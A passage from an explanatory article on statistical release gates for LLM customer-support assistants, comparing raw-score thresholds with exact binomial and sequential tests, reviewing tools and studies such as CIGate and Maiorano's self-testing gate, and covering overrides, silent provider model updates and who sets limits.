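A canary measures only the average rate over all questions. The chance-constrained inference that Mohandas proposes applies the limit to each question separately. The system generates many answers to one question, and an automatic check marks each as valid or hallucinated. After n answers, with a share r of them hallucinated, the true rate for that question is supposed to be within

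√(ln(2 × log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

of r, where δ is the allowed risk of error. The system recomputes this margin after every answer and gives one of three verdicts:

- "Feasible" means that r plus the margin is at or below the limit. The system generates one more answer and sends it to the user.
- "Infeasible" means that r minus the margin is above the limit, and the system declines to answer.
- "Undecided" means that the system has reached its maximum number of answers without either result, and it also declines.

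The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, a limit of 40 percent, at most 40 answers per question and a δ of 5 percent:

| Questions | Feasible | Infeasible | Average answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts | 100% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 |
| Hard or unanswerable | 0% | 100% | 6.1 |

The automatic check flagged none of the answers sent to users as hallucinated. However, Mohandas doesn't report the number of questions, and a limit that allows 40 percent of answers to be wrong is of little use for a support assistant. Two of the averages are also impossible under the stated formula. At this limit, the formula requires at least 17 answers to reach "feasible", even if none are hallucinated, and at least 7 to reach "infeasible", even if all are. The experiments must therefore have used a different rule, which makes them weak evidence for the published one.

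A stricter limit requires testing many more answers. The table gives the number of fault-free answers each test needs at 95 percent confidence. The last column uses Wald's ratio with 1 percent as the acceptable rate.

| Limit | Mohandas's bound | Exact test, fixed sample | Wald's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 1,222 | 59 | 73 |
| 2% | about 7,900 | 149 | 296 |

At 5 percent, the sequential method needs about 20 times as many answers as the exact test, although Mohandas presents it as a way to avoid conservative fixed-sample bounds. Repeated looks explain little of this difference, since Wald's ratio test also allows them and needs only 73 answers. The main cause is Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for the low variance of rare faults. The margin also grows slightly too slowly with the number of looks to hold at every sample size, but this hardly matters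 with a maximum of 40.

Even 73 answers to one question are far too many to generate while a customer waits. The method also needs an automatic check good enough to grade every answer, and a team that trusts such a check can send the customer an answer that has passed it. The verdicts are more useful before release, when the team can run its most common questions overnight and pass the infeasible ones to a person.

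*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) also uses a sequential rule to decide whether to release individual outputs. It measures how often the system releases a bad answer and how often it releases an answer when it could safely do so. By the second measure, declining half of the medium questions could be a serious shortcoming.

### What live traffic leaves out

Live traffic has the real mix of questions, the real tools, and customers who respond to what the new version tells them. But the answers aren't already graded. Crashes can be detected automatically, but a customer who reads a made-up refund period usually has no reason to doubt it, so the error may go unreported.

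Complaints are therefore a poor measure of hallucination. If customers report one hallucination in 20, a prompt with a true rate of 4 percent, twice the limit, has a 14 percent chance of drawing no complaints in 1,000 answers. To show from complaints alone that the hallucination rate is under 2 percent, the team would need about 3,000 answers without a complaint, and it would have to know the reporting rate. The reporting rate can also change with the prompt, since customers are less likely to question a more convincing hallucination.

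Grading a random sample of the canary's answers is safer. With 100,000 answers a month and a tenth of them in the canary, the team gets 969 answers in about three days. If a judge does the grading, its behaviour can change during the test. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, has the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. A new version of the assistant can't affect those grades, so any shift in them must come from the judge. In 60 runs where a different Gemini model silently replaced the judge, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the assistant. A standard test rerun after every observation gave false alarms in 75 percent of runs where nothing had changed.

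Live data are weakest for measuring gaps between groups. The support team can see which language a customer writes in, but usually not the customer's age, sex or ethnicity, and removing personal details to protect privacy makes these harder to determine. Guessing the group from a name or writing style makes gaps look smaller. If two groups are equally large and the guess is wrong for 10 percent of each, a true gap of 2 points appears as 1.6, and the candidate could pass a gate with a limit of 1.8 points. For groups that the team can't observe, paired prompts that differ only in the group they mention are a better test, even though no customer wrote them.

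## Building the gate into a release pipeline

A release pipeline runs a fixed series of automatic checks on each change before it reaches customers. A team can add a statistical gate with a few lines of code, but common practice is less strict. According to a post on the public sector blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, many organisations have no good criteria for ending testing and go by their reaction to the model's output. Teams that do have a rule often use a raw-score gate.

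### A raw-score gate over 38 runs

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, gives an unusually complete record of such a gate. The product was a marketing-analytics assistant that its developers were still testing in house. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate made 38 decisions, each on a run of 13 to 133 tests. It used five measures:

| Measure | Needed for promotion | Range over the 38 runs |
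|---|---|---|
| Tests completed without a fault | at least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept in longer research conversations | at least 90% | 100% |
| 95th percentile of response time | under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 96–100% |
| Sources cited where the answer needed them | at least 80% | 50–100% |

The gate promotes a version that meets all five limits. It rejects a version if any measure falls below 70 percent of its target, and holds any other version for engineers to examine, much as AGO sends versions to review. It promoted 36 versions, rejected two and held none. Both rejections came in the first two runs, when only half of the answers that needed a source cited one.

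The first measure is reported with the number of tests, so we can compute its bounds. In the worst run, 97 of 106 tests succeeded, which gives an exact 95 percent lower bound of 85.7 percent, well above the limit. The lower bound is also above the limit in every other run except two, which had only 13 tests each. All 13 tests succeeded in both, but with so few tests the lower bound is only 79.4 percent.

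The two kinds of gate nearly always give the same result here because the limit is so low. Maiorano set it 12 to 15 points below the assistant's usual success rate of 92 to 95 percent to avoid needless rejections. As a result, the gate rarely catches a moderate decline. A version whose true success rate had fallen to 85 percent would still pass a run of 106 tests about 93 percent of the time.

The safety scores were much closer to their limit. Maiorano reports them as percentages and doesn't give the number of safety tests. But even if all 133 tests in the largest run had been safety tests, a score of 97 percent would put the lower bound at only about 93 percent. None of the 38 runs could have shown at 95 percent confidence that the assistant met its 95 percent safety limit.

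How well the evidence supports the two rejections also depends on how many tests needed a source, which is not reported. A version exactly at the 80 percent limit would score 50 percent or less in 36 percent of runs if there were only two such tests, and in 3 percent of runs if there were ten. A real fault is plausible, since both runs scored 50 percent and the next run, with the same number of tests, scored 100 percent.

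Grading errors may have mattered more than sampling error. Two people and a language model judged 60 answers, 40 from tests that had passed and 20 from tests that had failed, without seeing the gate's verdicts. The two people agreed with the gate on 67 and 63 percent of the answers, little or no better than chance. Part of the disagreement was unavoidable, because 16 of the 20 failures were for slow responses, which a reader can't see in the text. But the language model rejected 9 of the 40 answers that had passed, for faults such as invented product features. If that share held for all passing tests, the assistant's real success rate would be about 76 percent, below the limit. This estimate is rough because the 40 answers were not a simple random sample.

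A team that copies the printed pseudocode should correct it first, because it treats a low value as bad for every measure, including response time. As printed, it would have held or rejected all 38 versions because their response times were acceptably low.

### Why teams use raw scores, and what their tools report

Raw-score gates are quick to run and easy to read. The median run for the marketing assistant took about seven minutes, and each extra test added about six seconds. Anyone on the team can check a score against a limit.

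They also catch versions so badly broken that no confidence interval is needed to block them. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) removed key safety instructions from a system that routes support tickets, then ran 60 cases from each of two ticket collections. The share of cases that passed the policy checks fell by 97 percentage points on one collection and 93 on the other.

A gate that checks only the observed pass rate is unreliable for versions near the limit. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, the documentation for a widely used open-source testing tool, gives an example script that stops a release when fewer than 95 percent of tests pass. On 100 tests, that script would have a 62 percent chance of letting through a version with a true fault rate of exactly 5 percent, and an 18 percent chance of letting through one with a rate of 8 percent.

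Other tools document similar gates. Langfuse's *Experiments in CI/CD* tells users to raise an error when a score violates their threshold, and PromptLayer's *CLI and CI* describes setting a minimum overall score. Braintrust's *Release criteria* says these criteria are often minimum scores, such as groundedness above 0.8. Openlayer advises blocking a release when groundedness is below 85 percent or the gap between demographic groups exceeds 5 points. With 100 answers from each of two groups and true rates of 10 and 18 percent, the true gap of 8 points would still pass the gap check about 30 percent of the time, because the observed gap would be 5 points or less.

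Some tools report confidence intervals. Microsoft has an automated evaluation for AI agents that shows confidence intervals for each measure and, when a team tests several agents, compares each pair statistically. The Azure DevOps version shows intervals for a single agent and significance tests for several. Patronus AI's *Confidence Intervals* describes a trial feature that computes intervals from past scores. Braintrust's *Confidence interval*, a glossary entry, recommends using intervals to avoid overreacting to noise.

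The team still has to write a rule that stops the release when the bound is on the wrong side of the limit, because displaying an interval doesn't block anything. That takes little work in Promptfoo or Langfuse, where users write the script that sets the failure condition. Once the team has fixed the sample size, the exact binomial rule of at most 12 faults in 969 answers is also as easy to read as a raw score. The main extra work is grading that many answers.

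### CIGate and the burden of proof

CIGate, a small open-source tool from July 2026, builds statistics into the release gate. It runs on each pull request, a proposed code change waiting for approval. It scores a sample of test cases, corrects the scores for the judge's known errors, and compares each kind of fault with the same kind in the version in use.

In its demonstration, a developer has changed a prompt to ask for helpful, complete answers with optional citations. CIGate tests the change on 60 of 300 invented cases, with a simple program standing in for the judge:

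| Check | Baseline pass rate | New pass rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 98.9% | 37.0% | 11.1–59.0% | regressed |
| Citation errors | 100% | 65.5% | 47.6–82.3% | regressed |
| Refusal | 93.2% | 76.5% | 55.9–91.9% | ok |
| Retrieval misses | 100% | 91.1% | 69.8–100% | ok |
| Format | 98.9% | 95.0% | 88.2–100% | ok |

CIGate blocks the change because of the two regressions. But it marks the refusal check "ok", even though that check fell by 16.7 points, which means more than three times as many failures. If the change had affected only refusals, CIGate would have let it through.

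CIGate blocks a change only when there is enough evidence that the drop exceeds a tolerance, set to 2 points in its sample settings. A drop within the tolerance would leave the refusal rate at 91.2 percent or higher, and the interval just reaches that value. CIGate also applies a Bonferroni correction across the five checks, which makes each drop harder to prove. The refusal rate would have had to fall by roughly 23 points, by the normal approximation, for CIGate to block the change.

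The project's introduction instead describes a gate on the interval's lower bound, which would pass a new version only if it is shown to be within 2 points of the baseline. The change would fail on refusals, where the lower bound is 55.9 percent, far below 91.2. It would also fail the other four checks, including format, because 60 cases are too few to rule out a 2-point drop.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* sets the bar higher still. In its process, a candidate must show a statistically significant improvement over the baseline on a fixed test set before its canary release. The same refusal result can therefore pass or fail depending on what the team has to prove:

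| What the data must show | Refusal result above | New version exactly as good as the old |
|---|---|---|
| A drop of more than 2 points, to block | passes | passes at least 95% of the time |
| No drop of more than 2 points, to promote | blocked | almost always blocked on 60 cases |
| An improvement, to promote | blocked | blocked about 95% of the time |

CIGate uses this rule because developers who see too many false alarms find ways around the gate, and a rule that blocked almost every harmless change would be useless on a busy project. The rule also catches large faults. In a trial with real models and 166 expert labels on commercial contracts, CIGate blocked a change that had cut the citation pass rate from 94 to 24 percent, at a cost of 39 cents. The rule suits a quick check on each change, but a pass means only that 60 cases did not prove serious harm.

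CIGate gives no verdict on a check when the interval is too wide or the judge is no better than chance. A team that uses it should decide whether a missing verdict blocks the change, because otherwise the checks with the weakest measurements will block the fewest changes.

### A working procedure

The support assistant's team can use both kinds of rule, a small check on each change and a full test before promotion. It should write the full test's rule down before anyone sees a result:

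| Item | Entry for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Fault | An answer with at least one claim that the current help pages don't support |
| Limit and confidence | Below 2% of answers, at 95% confidence |
| Sample | 969 recent customer questions, drawn at random after the developers have frozen the prompt |
| 0 to 12 faults | Promote |
| 13 to 27 faults | Not shown to be below the limit; hold |
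| 28 or more faults | Shown to be above the limit; reject |
| Override | Only the head of customer support, in writing |

The order matters because a team that already knows the count may be tempted to make a small exception. If the plan allows 12 faults and the team accepts 13, the chance of promoting a candidate whose true fault rate is exactly at the limit rises from 5 percent to 8.3 percent.

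For each test, the team should record the model, prompt, search index, settings, grading method and test set together, so that it can repeat the test and see what changed. In Langfuse's (2026) example for a support agent, the release workflow specifies the exact date of the test set's version. Maiorano's ticket-routing system keeps a frozen test set with a record of its source, size and random seed.

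The marketing assistant's main suite grew from 59 to 133 tests, and its success rate gradually fell. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder tests but concedes that only an experiment on a fixed set of tests could confirm this. The support team should therefore rerun the baseline whenever it changes its questions or its judge.

For each change, the team could run a small check that grades 60 answers and blocks the change if at least four are faulty. This would block 3 percent of prompts with a hallucination rate at the 2 percent limit, 22 percent of those with a rate of 4 percent, and 86 percent of those with a rate of 10 percent. The check saves the team from running the full test on very bad prompts, but it can't replace that test because it passes most prompts at twice the limit.

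The full test is too slow to run on every change. Producing 969 answers one after another, at six seconds each, takes more than an hour and a half. If a reviewer needs two minutes per answer, grading takes 32 hours.

A result of "not shown" holds the release and should lead to a definite next step. The developers can study the failed answers, change the prompt and submit it as a new candidate with new questions. They may instead want to retest the same prompt because they believe it is good and was unlucky. But two attempts at the full 5 percent would give a candidate at the limit a 9.75 percent chance of promotion. If the team wants to allow a second attempt, it should plan for it in advance and run each at 2.5 percent, which raises the zero-fault rule from 149 answers to 183. It also needs to define a new candidate, or a developer could get another attempt by making a trivial change to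 the prompt.

**Overrides.** Sometimes a company has good reason to ship a version that has not passed, for instance when the provider is about to retire the old model. In such cases, AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* calls for teams to document the remaining limitations and uncertainties, and for the people affected by the decision to review whether the business case still supports a release. For the support assistant, the written record should include the fault count, the upper bound, the reason for the override, the approver's name and a retest date.

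Overrides have to be rare for the confidence level to mean much. If the head of support overrode one hold or rejection in five regardless of quality, a candidate at the limit would ship 24 percent of the time. Recording overrides also lets the team grade the versions released by override. If their rates are usually below the limit, the test is probably too small.

### When the provider changes the model

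A gate in the team's own pipeline runs when the team changes something. But many products use a model through a provider's service, and the provider can change the model without changing its name or version number, so the change wouldn't trigger the gate. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. It also cites Anthropic's report on three faults in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

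One proposal is for the company using the model to write a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for its product. The company then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and a "compatibility gate" checks each group separately before the company adopts a model update. For example, a coding assistant might have to pass more than 95 percent of database tests, format every JSON output correctly and produce no security violations.

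The trial used 25 prompts, seven Claude models and three to five runs of each prompt. Code for databases and logins stayed stable from model to model, while tasks with JSON output often broke. Some models added explanations that the prompt had forbidden, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. An overall score could have hidden these failures, which is a good argument for scoring groups of tasks separately.

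The evidence for a silent update is much weaker. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test the next. Chishti and colleagues think this suggests a change in the provider's systems, but they also found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary randomness could explain a single failure.

They concede that they chose their thresholds by intuition and leave open how to include statistical confidence, which the exact binomial rule partly resolves. No test can prove that there are no security violations, so the company would have to choose a small limit above zero and a sample large enough to test for it.

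A gate can hold an update back only if the team has another version to use. If the provider offers fixed model versions, the team should use one and treat each move to a newer version as a release candidate. If it doesn't, a silent update reaches customers before the team can test it, and the team can only detect it and respond.

The 60-answer check can serve as a nightly alarm that uses different questions each night and sounds at four or more faults. If the support assistant's true rate is 1 percent and the grades are correct, the alarm will sound by chance about once a year. If an update raises the rate to 10 percent, it will probably sound on the first night. At 4 percent, it will take about five nights on average. The team needs a response ready for when it sounds, such as switching to another model that has already passed the gate or sending risky questions to people. Once the team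 knows the model has changed, the old test result no longer counts and the full test has to run again.

### Who sets the limits

The developers whose prompt is under test benefit from an easy gate, so they should not set the limit alone. AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), a guide for teams that build AI products, divides the work among three groups. Specialists in responsible AI set the policies an organisation needs, technical leaders standardise how its teams balance risks, and builders apply both to a particular product. One of the guide's eight areas of work is defining clear, testable release criteria.

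The guide leaves the choice of measures and limits to the team, and describes its advice as "considerations, not recommendations or requirements". AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* suggests that teams list where meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet, choose limits with those conflicts in mind, and record their reasons. The support team would face such a conflict if it lowered hallucinations by having the assistant refuse more questions.

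For bias, AWS's *RAIRC03-BP02 Measure fairness as unwanted bias across stakeholder groups* recommends calculating the differences in performance between groups and comparing them with acceptable thresholds. It also suggests testing pairs of inputs that differ only in a demographic detail, and groups that combine several characteristics.

AWS's guidance on bias, trade-offs and unmet criteria does not require a stated confidence level. A team could follow it with a gate that only compares raw scores with the limit, and the results would be least reliable for the combined groups, which usually have the fewest cases. A similar US government control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GV-1.3-002*, requires minimum thresholds as part of the "go/no-go" deployment decision, but it does not require a confidence level either. A team using either source has to add α and the sample size itself.

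The limit should depend on how much harm failures cause. Maiorano based most of the marketing assistant's limits on how well it already performed, which helps to detect a collapse but doesn't establish that one failure in five is acceptable to users. If each of the support assistant's hallucinated answers costs the company an average of $5 to correct, the 2,000 a month that a 2 percent limit allows could cost up to $10,000. A 1 percent limit would halve that maximum, but to give a prompt with a true rate of 0.5 percent an 80 percent chance of passing, reviewers would have to grade nearly 2,000 answers per release instead of 969. The head of customer support can weigh the cost of corrections against the cost of grading, with a specialist to check for harms that don't appear in the company's accounts, such as a customer giving up a refund they were owed.
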